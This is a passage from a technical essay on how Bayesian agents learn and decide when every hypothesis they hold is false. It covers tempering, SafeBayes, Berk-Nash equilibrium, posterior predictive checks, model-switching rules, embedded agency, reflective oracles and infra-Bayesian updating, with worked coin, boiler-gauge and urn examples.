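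The agent can't reliably choose that rate by ordinary Bayesian means. In the regression experiments, doing so led to a rate close to 1, because it favours the mixture for its low log loss, which was the source of the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, instead chooses the rate by measuring how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior would have predicted each new data point. A mixture of bad models that predicts well only on average scores badly on this test. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did almost as well as ordinary Bayes. Grünwald and van Ommen say in a supplement that neither tempering nor SafeBayes can handle some other problems with misspecified models.

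### Predicting with several false hypotheses

Tempering slows the agent's learning, but any fixed positive rate still leads to near-certainty about one hypothesis. For the coin, a rate of 0.1 only makes 1,000 tosses count as 100. Near-certainty suits someone who wants the best single model, as in the regression. But someone who wants to forecast the coin would do better with weights of 1/3 on 0.3 and 2/3 on 0.6, which give a forecast of exactly 0.5.

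McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, propose a way to learn such weights. They change the order of two operations. Ordinary updating takes the log loss of each hypothesis and then averages, while their posterior averages the hypotheses' forecasts and then takes the log loss of the result. In its simplest form, for data x₁, x₂, …, the agent minimizes

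−Σᵢ ln [ Σ q(H) P(xᵢ | H) ] + D(q ‖ prior).

The table compares the three methods on the coin, assuming that exactly half of the tosses are heads.

| Method | Weight on 0.6 after 100 tosses | Forecast of heads | Weight on 0.6 after 1,000 tosses | Forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary updating | 0.999 | 0.600 | Over 0.999 | 0.600 |
| Tempered, rate 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.498 | 0.999 | 0.600 |
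| Predictively oriented | 0.65 | 0.495 | 0.66 | 0.499 |

The tempered forecast is good at 100 tosses only because the agent's weights happen to be right at that point, before more data moves them to the wrong values. The predictively oriented weights stay near 2/3 and 1/3 however much data comes in. If one hypothesis on the list is true, they concentrate on it, much as an ordinary posterior does.

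McLatchie and colleagues argue that lasting uncertainty of this sort is closer to how scientists think. The standard model of cosmology predicts an expansion rate for the universe that contradicts direct measurements. More measurements of the same kind wouldn't make cosmologists surer of the best-fitting version of that model.

The new weights have drawbacks. An agent that receives another data point can't compute its updated weights from the old weights and that point alone, as it could with conditionalization or tempering. The weights are also easy to misread. If the agent took 2/3 and 1/3 as its odds about one fixed coin, it would expect either about 600 or about 300 heads in the next 1,000 tosses. It gets the right answer, about 500, only by treating each toss as a fresh draw from the mixture. Nor can the agent rely on lasting uncertainty to reveal that all its hypotheses are false. If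 the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the best mixture of 0.3 and 0.6 puts all its weight on 0.6, so the agent ends up as certain as it would be if 0.6 were true.

Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving, and the review gives no general recipe. Much of the work it covers sets the learning rate so that error bars have the right width in repeated samples, but a single rate can't in general do this for every quantity in a model at once. More flexible models would avoid many of these problems, but they can be harder to interpret and compute, and even very complex ones may be misspecified. All the repairs use only the hypotheses the agent already has. An engineer who tempered her updates would become convinced more slowly that her gauge is accurate, but she would still have no hypothesis that covers the replay.

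### When actions produce the evidence

In these examples, the agent's beliefs did not affect the data. But an agent that acts on its beliefs changes what it sees, so which hypothesis fits best can depend on the agent's actions. Those actions depend in turn on which hypothesis the agent thinks fits best.

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define a resting point for this process. An agent's behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions:

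1. Every action it takes is the best one, given its beliefs.
2. Its beliefs give positive probability only to the hypotheses with the smallest KL divergence from the truth, averaged over its actions in proportion to how often it takes them.

The second condition of an ordinary Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, is that beliefs are correct. Here they only have to be the best available to the agent, given the data its own actions produce.

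In one of their examples, which goes back to a story told by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, an instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticizes the performance, then watches the student perform again. The two performances are independent, and feedback has no effect. After an unusually good performance the next one is likely to be worse, and after an unusually bad one it is likely to be better, because extreme results are rare. The instructor overlooks this. She believes that the second performance equals the first plus some effect of praise or criticism plus noise, and she has to learn the two effects.

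Suppose performance is measured in standard deviations from the average. The instructor wants the second performance to be good, but she dislikes giving dishonest feedback, such as criticism of above-average work. Dishonest feedback lowers her payoff by 1.8 times the first performance's distance from the average. She starts out honest and praises everything above average. Each time she learns the effects of her current policy, she adopts the policy that looks best given them.

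| She praises performances above | Average change after criticism | Average change after praise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.80 | −0.80 |
| 0.89 | +0.33 | −1.44 |
| 1.01 | +0.28 | −1.53 |

In the first row, criticism seems to help and praise seems to hurt, and their apparent effects differ by 1.6. Criticizing a good performance is then worth the dishonesty if the performance is less than 1.6/1.8, or 0.89, above average, so she raises her threshold to 0.89. She now praises only very good performances, which are followed by a larger average drop, so praise looks even more harmful. The threshold settles at about 1.01. At that point, she criticizes the above-average performances that fall below it, which are about a third of all performances, and her records match her beliefs about the average effect of each kind of feedback.

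The instructor praises and criticizes all the time, whereas the agent with a dogmatic prior never takes the action that would expose its mistake. Esponda and Pouzo stress that, under misspecification, beliefs can stay wrong even if the agent never stops experimenting. But if the instructor tossed a coin to decide whether to praise, the average change after each kind of feedback would be zero, and she would correctly conclude that neither has any effect. Once she went back to choosing her feedback by performance, the new records would begin to mislead her again.

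### Which errors last

A false model can also keep an agent from settling on one action. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10, and would sell an average of 34 units at the low price and 2 at the high one. The seller believes that sales follow a straight line, a − b × price, with a between 33 and 40 and b between 3 and 3.5. The true line has a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those limits.

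If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting line is 40 − 3 × price. It predicts the actual sales of 34 exactly, but it predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, which would bring in 100 instead of 68. So the seller raises the price to 10 and sells only 2 units. If the seller keeps that price long enough for the new data to dominate, every line that fits them predicts sales of at least 26 at the low price, and the seller switches back. Neither price on its own is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the remaining one, and believes that both prices bring in the same revenue.

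Esponda and Pouzo prove that, for finite sets of actions and outcomes and under mild assumptions, at least one equilibrium exists. They also prove that if the behaviour of Bayesian learners settles down, it settles on an equilibrium. (Their proof adds small random disturbances to payoffs and assumes that agents look only one period ahead.) The theorem doesn't imply that behaviour will settle down, and their later work covers cases in which it may not. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies that work to language models and describes a procedure for finding every action that can persist. The procedure starts with a list of all the actions and deletes any that can't be justified by a belief the agent could learn from data produced by the actions still on the list. It repeats this step until no more can be deleted. Any action the agent keeps returning to survives, and both of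 the seller's prices do.

An agent's errors eventually disappear if its model contains the truth and its actions produce enough data to identify the truth. An equilibrium is then an ordinary Nash equilibrium. If the model contains the truth but the agent never tries some actions, its false beliefs about those actions can persist.

Some false models still lead to the right choice. Esponda and Pouzo describe a worker whose tax rate rises with income but who thinks every extra pound is taxed at the same rate. Suppose the worker fits a straight line, which need not pass through zero, to past tax bills, and the random part of income is normally distributed. The slope of the line then equals the true average tax rate on an extra pound at the worker's current effort. That rate is all the worker needs to know about the tax system to decide how hard to work, so the worker makes the right choice. A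 worker who instead assumes that tax is a fixed share of total income mistakes that share for the higher rate on an extra pound, and works too much.

The instructor's model needs only one more term. If it let the second performance depend on the first in any proportion, she would learn that the proportion is zero and that her feedback has no effect. But her current model fixes the proportion at one and gives every other value a probability of zero, so updating won't add the term, however many students she teaches.

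## Noticing from the inside that the models are wrong

Suppose a coin lands heads, then tails, and keeps alternating for 100 tosses. A Bayesian agent that takes the tosses to be independent, and is learning only θ, the coin's probability of heads, would not suspect a trick, though most people soon would. Under each of its hypotheses, every ordering of 50 heads and 50 tails has the same probability, θ⁵⁰(1 − θ)⁵⁰, so perfect alternation changes its beliefs exactly as any other ordering would. If it began with a flat prior, it is now 95 per cent sure that θ lies between 0.40 and 0.60, and it gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss.

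The pattern shows up when we count runs, which are unbroken stretches of the same result. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, each toss after the first starts a new run with probability 1/2. The expected number of runs is therefore 1 + 99/2 = 50.5, with a standard deviation of √99/2, or about 5. The actual number is 100, about ten standard deviations above the expected number.

Weinstein (2012), in *A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing*, uses an alternating coin to show what can go wrong with a prior that looks sensible for an unknown coin. The failure is also hard for the agent to notice. In *Analogy between (a) model checking in Bayesian statistics...* (2024), Andrew Gelman welcomes the fact that Bayesian inference can give ridiculous answers, because they alert the user to a faulty model. But the agent's estimate of 1/2 for this coin looks reasonable,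 and it is the correct long-run frequency. Scoring its forecasts wouldn't reveal the problem either. The fair-coin model gives every sequence of 100 tosses a probability of 1/2¹⁰⁰, so its log loss is 0.69 nats per toss, exactly as expected, whatever the coin does.

### Comparing real data with simulated data

Statisticians have made the count of runs into a general method, the predictive check. George Box set out one version in 1980. The version that Gelman and his co-authors recommend goes like this for the coin:

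1. Choose a summary of the data, called a test statistic. Here it is the number of runs.
2. Draw a value of θ from the posterior.
3. Simulate 100 tosses with that θ and count the runs.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Find the share of simulated sequences with at least as many runs as the real one.

Write y for the real data, yʳᵉᵖ for a simulated set and T for the test statistic. The share in step 5 estimates

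p = P( T(yʳᵉᵖ) ≥ T(y) | y ).

For the alternating coin, p is about 10⁻³⁰, so none of the simulated sequences would come close to the observed one. The agent could run this check from the inside because it requires only the agent's own data and model.

Box's version draws θ from the prior instead. This matters because the posterior is already fitted to the data. Suppose a different coin lands heads 90 times in 100, and the test statistic is the number of heads.

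| Prior for θ | Heads expected from the prior | Heads expected from the posterior | Distance of 90 from each, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 50 ± 29 | 89 ± 4 | 1.4 and 0.2 |
| Bell-shaped, 0.50 ± 0.05 | 50 ± 7 | 70 ± 6 | 5.7 and 3.6 |

The second prior was badly wrong. Of the two checks, the one based on the posterior is more lenient because it uses the data twice, first to fit the model and then to test it. With the flat prior, any number of heads would pass this check.

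Critics say that this double use gives posterior checks too little power to find faults, and they have proposed various corrections. One can reply that the checks are most lenient on features the model fits almost automatically, such as the number of heads, and that no value of θ can fit the order of the tosses. In *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks* (2014), Gelman and Greenland, an epidemiologist, disagree about such checks. Gelman argues that a check is meant to show how a model fails, not to reject models at some fixed rate, since we already know that nearly all of them are false.

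Gelman and Shalizi, following the philosopher Deborah Mayo, say that passing a check supports a model only if the model would probably have failed had it been wrong in the relevant way. They give an example where checking only the averages would have missed the problem. Networks simulated from models of a social network matched the real one on average, but each simulated network resembled one of two extremes, and the real one resembled neither.

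### Does a check need an alternative?

Gelman and Shalizi hold that model checking is not part of Bayesian updating. Updating compares the hypotheses the agent already has, whereas a check compares one model with the data, so the agent can reject that model without having an alternative.

Gelman and Shalizi give an example from a study of what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. The usual model assumed that redrawing shifts the advantage of one party by the same amount everywhere. When the researchers plotted the data against the fitted lines, they saw that a party's earlier advantage predicted its later one much less well in states that had redrawn their districts. They then wrote a model that allowed for this, and learned from it that redrawing mainly reduced the advantage of whichever party had one. Gelman and Shalizi also point out that physicists around 1900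 could tell that Newtonian physics had serious problems before they had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it.

When a psychology journal published their paper in 2013, it printed several commentaries alongside. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, agree that a list of posterior probabilities isn't all there is to inference, but want to keep Bayesian confirmation theory at the centre. Their humble Bayesian checks her models and asks whether her conclusions can reasonably be applied to the real world. (Romeijn later developed open-minded Bayesianism with Wenmackers.)

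Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, argues that the check should itself be done by Bayesian inference. He simulated 50 data points from a gentle curve with a few outliers and fitted a straight line. To test for curvature, he added up how far the two end points lay above the line and how far the two middle points lay below it. The total was 7.5, whereas a straight line predicts about zero, but the p-value was 0.116, too large by the usual standards to reject the line. He then fitted a model with an extra term for curvature. The estimate was 0.23, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.20 to 0.26, which is clear evidence of a curve.

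Kruschke concludes that an analyst who suspects a pattern should write it into a larger model and estimate it. Otherwise, someone who wants to reject a model can keep trying statistics until one gives a small p-value, and someone who wants to keep it can stop at the first large one. His comparison slightly favoured the larger model, which used all 50 data points and allowed for outliers, while his statistic used only four points. His worry about who picks the statistic is still reasonable.

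He even suggests that noticing a pattern in a graph may be Bayesian. On some theories of perception, people have a prior over a large stock of patterns they can see. Most people assume that light comes from above, for instance, so a shaded disc looks like a bump when its lighter side is at the top and like a hollow when it is turned upside down.

The dispute is then about whether choosing a statistic already assumes an alternative hypothesis. In the coin example, it nearly does. Suppose the agent had given a prior probability of one in a million to a coin that switches sides with some fixed probability, and had no idea what that probability was. On this hypothesis, 99 switches out of 99 have a probability of 1/100, compared with 1/2⁹⁹ for a fair coin. After updating, the odds are about 6 × 10²¹ to 1 in favour of the switching coin. Anyone who thought of counting runs could also have thought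 of this hypothesis and included it in the update.

Counting runs is also little help in detecting other patterns. If the coin repeats heads, heads, tails, tails, there are 50 runs in 100 tosses, almost exactly the number expected by chance. Comparing each toss with the one two places earlier would reveal this pattern, because the two always differ, but someone has to think of making that comparison.

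An agent can't avoid choosing a statistic by using every possible one, because every sequence is extreme on some statistic. It could try to compress the record with a program like those that shrink computer files. A given compressor can shorten a fair coin's sequence by 20 bits or more in at most about one in a million cases. A decent compressor would detect both of the patterns above. But choosing a compressor amounts to choosing a prior, since a code that stores a sequence in L bits corresponds to a hypothesis space that gives the sequence a probability of 1/2ᴸ.

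Still, choosing a statistic commits the agent to much less than adding a hypothesis does. The agent needn't specify how probable the alternative is or exactly what it predicts. The political scientists who plotted the redistricting data had no second model to estimate at the time.

Weinstein proved that for any agent that mostly updates by Bayes' rule but sometimes replaces its model, some pure Bayesian with a larger prior makes the same forecast of each next observation. In that sense, model checking can always be treated as part of Bayesian updating. But the larger prior has to include every model the agent would ever adopt, and Weinstein compares writing it down beforehand to a chess player having to settle an entire strategy before the first move. So it seems to me that Gelman and Shalizi are right about what people can actually do, and that their critics are right that a sufficiently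 informed onlooker could describe the result as Bayesian. Putnam's argument applies under either description: if a computer can run the whole procedure, including the tests and replacements, then there is some computable sequence that the procedure never learns to predict.

CBMS-MUM (2012), a set of lecture slides on model criticism, treats checking as exploratory and brings in alternatives only if needed. But it adds that someone with no alternatives at all can't reject a model. A rule for rejecting a model after a failed check therefore has to include a way of choosing the next one.

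### Rules for replacing a model

Pietro Ortoleva, whose idea Schipper extended to growing awareness, proposed one such rule. Ortoleva (2010), in *Modeling the Change of Paradigm*, published in its final form in 2012, describes an agent with several priors, a degree of confidence ρ in each, and a threshold ε. She works with the prior in which she has most confidence, π₀. When she learns E,

- if π₀(E) > ε, she keeps π₀ and conditionalizes on E;
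- if π₀(E) ≤ ε, she switches to the prior π with the highest value of ρ(π) × π(E), and conditionalizes that on E.

Suppose her threshold is 0.01, and she learns that a coin alternated throughout ten tosses.

| Prior | Confidence in it | Probability of ten alternating tosses | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair and independent | 0.90 | 0.002 | 0.0018 |
| Repeats its last result nine times in ten | 0.06 | 0.000000001 | Almost 0 |
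| Switches nine times in ten | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.015 |

She starts with the fair coin. The news has a probability below the threshold under that hypothesis, so she rejects it and adopts the switching coin, which has the highest product. Her probability that the next toss will differ from the last rises from 0.5 to 0.9. An ordinary Bayesian who averaged over all three priors would have reached 0.86.

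This agent can come to believe something her working prior gave probability zero. The theorem about zero priors doesn't apply, because she has replaced the prior instead of conditionalizing it. If the threshold is zero, she departs from Bayes' rule only after news she had thought impossible. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Ordered Surprises and Conditional Probability Systems*, study a special case of the rule for such news, in which the agent adopts the first in a ranked list of fallback beliefs that is consistent with what happened.

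However, someone has to supply the priors, her confidence in each, and the threshold in advance. At least one prior must give the news a positive probability, and the rule must always select a single prior. Ortoleva stresses this last condition because without it the rule would fit any sequence of beliefs. Schipper also notes that the set of priors never changes, so the rule cannot add a pattern that is missing from all of them.

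Weinstein objects that a low threshold doesn't make changes of model rare, since it may be certain that some improbable event will occur. For example, each exact sequence of ten tosses has a probability of 1/1,024 on the fair-coin prior. If the agent learned the exact sequence, she would reject that prior whatever the sequence was, though she might then choose it again.

Weinstein's remedy lets an agent change models when she notices a pattern such as an alternating coin, but limits the total probability of her ever doing so, as judged by her first model, to a small number α. Such an agent departs from Bayes' rule, so she can accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Weinstein proves that this sure loss is at most α times the most she can win or lose on bets made after a change. If α is 5 per cent and she never has more than $100 at stake after a change, her sure loss is at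 most $5.

To stay within the limit, she has to plan her tests a little ahead. Suppose she becomes suspicious after 12 alternating tosses. She can decide then to reject her model if the next ten continue the pattern. If her model is a fair coin, the chance of that is 1/1,024, so the test uses about 0.001 of her 0.05. She also avoids using the same data twice, because she tests her suspicion on new tosses.

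Cho and Kasa (2015), in *Learning and Model Validation*, study a rule that they think resembles what central banks do. The agent has a set of models and suspects all of them are wrong. Each period it tests the model it is using. If the model passes, the agent updates it and acts as if it would use it for ever. If the model fails, the agent picks another at random, favouring those with a better forecasting record.

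In their main example, a central bank sets an inflation target. Only unexpected inflation lowers unemployment, so the bank gains nothing from steady inflation. Its first model leaves out the public's expectations, so in that model all inflation lowers unemployment. With this model, inflation climbs towards 5 per cent, occasionally collapses to zero and then climbs again. The example then adds a second model, in which inflation doesn't affect unemployment and the best target is zero.

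If the bank averages over the two models by Bayes' rule, it eventually becomes convinced that the first is true. The second model leads to better policy but isn't exactly true, because it ignores how the bank's policy affects the data. The bank can adjust the first model's coefficients to fit the data its policy produces. If the bank tests its models instead, the first one fails when inflation collapses, and the bank switches to the second and almost never goes back.

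This advantage over averaging is real but not dependable, because in another example in the same paper, validation leads the bank to the wrong model. *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging* (Cho and Kasa, 2020) shows a further problem with averaging, which is that an agent that mixes a model with constant parameters and one with changing parameters can cause the instability it fears.

The bank, too, must start with a set of models, a test and a method of choosing a replacement. Cho and Kasa say that the job of theorists is to persuade policymakers to add good models to the set, so new ideas reach the bank from people outside the procedure. *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* (2026) has a related rule, under which the agent switches when a rival model's likelihood, averaged over its parameters, is large enough relative to the current model's. A misspecified model never lasts under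 this rule if the rival is correctly specified, but somebody has to supply the rival.

### What no check can detect

Some errors escape every check on a given body of data. Let P be the probabilities that the agent's frame gives to all the records it could end up with, and P′ those of an alternative. Any check, however clever, amounts to a list of records that set off an alarm. If P and P′ agree on every record, then

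P′(alarm) = Σ P′(y) = Σ P(y) = P(alarm),

where both sums run over the records y on that list. A check that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time when the frame is right will also sound 5 per cent of the time when the alternative is true. Neither the alarm nor its absence is evidence for one over the other. Adding more statistics or a faster computer doesn't help.

If a model is nearly right, a check can detect its error only slightly more often than it gives a false alarm. For example, suppose an agent models a coin as fair when its chance of heads is 0.501. A standard inequality implies that no check on 1,000 tosses can raise an alarm more than about 3 percentage points more often for this coin than for a fair one. A check with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would therefore miss the bias more than nine times in ten.

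Gelman and Shalizi accept that no model is safe from criticism, even if it passes every possible check. Modern models contain many quantities that nobody can observe, and different values of these may fit the data equally well. A sensitivity analysis can sometimes help, which Jewson explains as changing the model slightly and seeing whether the conclusions change. Two models that predict the same data can lead to very different conclusions, and comparing them shows the analyst which conclusions rest on an assumption the data can't test. But the analyst has to think of the second model, and Jewson says people often try whichever alternatives come to mind.

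### A second instrument

An agent at this limit needs a different kind of data. In their election study, Gelman and Shalizi noticed that, oddly, New Yorkers in the second-lowest income group seemed to support John McCain much more than those in the groups just above and below. They saw the same pattern in the raw survey responses. They thought they might have learned all they could from that survey, and that the natural next step was to look at others.

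The engineer is in a similar position if her gauge replays a long recording that never repeats. Its readings have the same average, spread and kind of last digits as live ones, so she fits a mechanical dial to the boiler as a check. Suppose the pressure varies around 5 bar with a standard deviation of 0.1 bar, and each instrument adds a random error with the same standard deviation. The two sets of readings should then have a correlation of 0.5 if the gauge is live, and zero if it is replaying last month's readings.

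Under both hypotheses in her original table, "accurate" and "reads high", the correlation should be 0.5, because a gauge that reads high by a constant amount still rises and falls with the pressure. After 100 pairs of readings, taken far enough apart to be independent, she would expect a correlation between about 0.35 and 0.65. A correlation near zero would be strong evidence against both hypotheses, even if she had not yet thought of a replay. If she had already included a replay at odds of 99 to 1 against, about 24 pairs would typically bring the odds to even.

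She now also has to assume that the dial responds to the present pressure and that its errors are unrelated to the gauge's. If the correlation is near zero, she can't tell which assumption has failed. The gauge may be replaying old readings, the dial may have stuck, or scale may have blocked a pipe that feeds them both. A correlation of 0.5 doesn't prove that nothing is wrong either. If a fitter has connected both instruments to the boiler next door, which also runs at about 5 bar, their readings will still correlate as expected. No check on the paired readings could reveal this, but she could vent some steam from her own boiler and see whether either reading falls.

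## Choosing actions when the truth may lie outside the hypothesis space

The engineer can fit a dial and vent some steam, but she must decide whether to keep the boiler running without being able to rule out every mistake. The standard advice is to take the action with the highest expected value under her posterior. Most guarantees for that advice assume that the prior gives the truth positive probability, which computer scientists call realizability. Without realizability, an agent can still predict nearly as well as its best hypothesis, but choosing good actions is harder. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that the optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume that its environment is in its hypothesis space.

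### An agent inside the world it models

AIXI can consider every computable environment only because it is uncomputable itself, so it is not part of any of them. A real agent is "embedded", meaning that it is part of its environment. A complete model of that environment would have to include the whole agent, including the model itself, and the rest of the world, so it would not fit inside the agent. An embedded agent's models therefore leave things out, and if each hypothesis has to be a complete model, none of the agent's hypotheses is true.

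A description can be much smaller than the thing it describes, and the exact laws of physics and the initial state of the universe might fit in a notebook. Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent might know these, but it could work out only a few of their consequences. Bayes' theorem requires likelihoods, and nobody could calculate from the laws of physics how often a particular gauge shows more than 5.2 bar.

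A model can also change what it describes. In one example, somebody tries to map the final route of an unfinished road, but the builders look at the map and deliberately choose a different route, so no map they can see will be accurate.

### Two agents that predict each other

Something similar happens when two Bayesian agents model each other. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who try to learn each other's strategies in a repeated game. A player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. If every player's prior contains one, the players learn to predict each other and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, in which each strategy is a best response to the others.

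This condition is hard to meet. In matching pennies, Ann and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ann wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. Suppose they play forever, care only about the current round and never randomize, and suppose both priors contain a grain of truth.

1. Each player's forecasts of the other's next move eventually become correct and nearly certain.
2. From then on, Ann shows the side that Ben is about to show, and Ben shows the opposite of what Ann is about to show.
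3. The coins would then have to match and differ in the same round, which is impossible.

At least one of them must therefore have given the other's strategy probability zero. Randomizing would avoid the contradiction, but a player who maximizes expected reward has no reason to randomize unless both moves are exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that such ties almost never occur if small random amounts alter the payoffs. Simulation doesn't help either, because if Ann's program runs Ben's to predict his move, and his runs hers, neither ever makes a move.

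Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, describe a small set of strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each strategy cooperates until a given date, or until someone else defects, and defects from then on. Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies the other is using, the set contains a best response. It is difficult to find a set that has this property and is also wide enough to be interesting.

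### What a reflective oracle restores

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano described a hypothetical oracle, a device that answers questions no ordinary computer can. A program can ask it whether a given program, which may use the same oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above p. The oracle answers correctly if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

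The random answers prevent paradoxes. For example, suppose a program queries whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite "yes" or "no" would be wrong. The only consistent answer is a fair coin toss, which makes the program output 1 exactly half the time.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) used this oracle to build a class of environments that can contain Bayesian agents with priors over that same class. Wyeth and colleagues later completed the proof for Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games. Short-sighted players of matching pennies eventually show each side about half the time, because the oracle influences their beliefs enough to make the two moves exactly equal in value. Foster and Young's result doesn't apply, since the class is countable and excludes payoffs altered by arbitrary real numbers.

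*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extended the construction to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent. The class contains all computable universes and also those inhabited by such agents, and the agents' forecasts converge on the truth. An agent can also treat its own choice as evidence about similar agents. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it cooperates because it expects the copy to do the same.

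The proposal has two versions. The first uses a reflective oracle, which assigns arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish, and this affects the agent's forecasts. The second uses a new oracle that answers questions about the agent's own universal predictor and leaves such programs out, but all agents must share one prior, may consult the oracle only a limited number of times per action, and can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

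Accurate forecasts still don't ensure good actions. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any environment and any set of deterministic policies, there are beliefs that make those policies an equilibrium. As with the dogmatic prior, each agent can believe that departing from its policy would lead to disaster.

These constructions show that agents can predict one another without contradiction, but they don't give a real agent a hypothesis space that contains its world. A computer can approximate some reflective oracles, but it can never determine how close its approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues themselves find it hard to justify assuming that all players use the same oracle.

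### Preparing for the worst

An agent can also give up the single prior. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that it start with a set C of probability distributions and choose the action a whose expected value is highest in the worst case:

maximize over a: min over p in C of E_p[u(a)],

where u(a) is the value of the action's outcome and E_p is the expectation under p.

Suppose the engineer thinks that the probability of dangerous pressure is somewhere between 0.001 and 0.05, and values the outcomes as follows.

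| Action | If pressure is safe | If it is dangerous | Expected value at 0.001 | Expected value at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at full power | 10 | −1,000 | 8.99 | −40.5 |
| Run at low power | 4 | −50 | 3.95 | 1.3 |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Low power has the best worst case, 1.3, so she chooses it. If she had used a single probability below about 0.006, she would have run the boiler at full power.

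She can do this without a theory of what might be wrong with the gauge, because "dangerous pressure" covers a replay, a blocked pipe and anything else she hasn't thought of. But her choice depends largely on the upper limit. If she lowered it to 0.001 she would choose full power, and if she raised it to 0.1 she would shut the boiler down.

### A penalty for leaving the models

The economists Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Lars Peter Hansen, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci proposed a rule for someone who has good reasons for a set of models, Q, but suspects that all of them are wrong. In its best-known form, the value of an action is

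V(a) = min over p of { E_p[u(a)] + λ × min over q in Q of D(p ‖ q) }.

We can picture an opponent who picks any distribution p to make the action do badly, but incurs a penalty of λ for every nat of KL divergence between p and the nearest model. We set λ high when we trust the models. As λ grows, the opponent stays closer to the models, and the rule approaches choosing the action with the best worst case over Q.

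Suppose the engineer has one model, which gives dangerous pressure a probability of 0.001.

| λ | Probability of danger the opponent picks against full power | V(full power) | V(low power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 8.3 | 3.9 |
| 200 | 0.135 | −18.8 | 3.9 |

If she trusts her model less, she switches to low power. Distorting the odds gains the opponent little when the possible loss is only 50, so the value of low power barely changes.

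This protection doesn't cover events that all her models rule out. The divergence is infinite if p gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under q, so the opponent never chooses such a p. If her model gave dangerous pressure a probability of zero, full power would be worth 10 however little she trusted the model. She also has to choose λ, and the formula doesn't provide a way to do so.

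Worst-case choice doesn't by itself determine how the set of probability distributions should change with new evidence. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, derive the set from an ordinary posterior over models and a separate measure of the agent's caution. With two possible states, the set is an interval of probabilities that widens as caution increases. Under certain conditions, the set shrinks to a single distribution as the posterior concentrates on one model.

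That is sensible if the model is true. But a posterior can also concentrate on the least bad of several false models, and the agent would then become sure of something false and stop being cautious. Van Oosten and Wang address this danger separately, with an adjustment based on KL divergence.

### Hypotheses that describe part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing a more ambitious theory, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis gives a probability to everything the agent might observe, whereas an infra-Bayesian one may be only a partial description. For example, "every second digit repeats the one before it" doesn't restrict the other digits. Formally, this hypothesis is the set of all distributions under which the rule holds. An agent can assign prior probabilities to several such hypotheses and plan for the worst case within each.

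Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating one. Daniel Ellsberg's urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Suppose a player wins 1 if the ball drawn is yellow. If it isn't, she learns this, then bets on red or black and wins 1 if she is right. Before the draw, a plan to bet on black wins if the ball is black or yellow, which has a probability of exactly 2/3. A plan to bet on red may have only a 1/3 probability of winning, so she plans to bet on black.

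Now she hears that the ball isn't yellow. If she conditionalizes each distribution separately, the probability of black could be as low as zero, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. She therefore switches to red, although she had already taken this possible news into account in her plan. If she foresees the switch, she should be willing to pay up to 1/3 to bet on black without hearing anything. An ordinary Bayesian never has this kind of reason to refuse free evidence.

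The infra-Bayesian update avoids the reversal by adding an offset to each distribution, equal to the player's expected winnings from the case that didn't happen.

| What the urn contains | Offset from yellow | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 yellow, no black | 2/3 | 1/3 + 2/3 = 1 | 0 + 2/3 = 2/3 |
| 60 black, no yellow | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Worst case | | 1/3 | 2/3 |

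She sticks with black and no longer has a reason to avoid the news. In general, each member of the set consists of a probability distribution μ, a scale s and an offset b, and it gives a reward function f the value s × E_μ[f] + b. The agent judges f by the lowest of these values. It also rescales the values after each update, which doesn't change their order. If the set has only one member, the rule reduces to conditionalization. Otherwise, the agent's update can depend on what it stood to gain. If yellow had paid nothing, the player would have bet on red both before and after the news.

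If the world satisfies a partial description, the true distribution belongs to the set, so the agent's expected reward can't be lower than the worst case it planned for, however the rest of the world behaves. An agent that doesn't know which description holds has to learn this, and it isn't obvious that it can.

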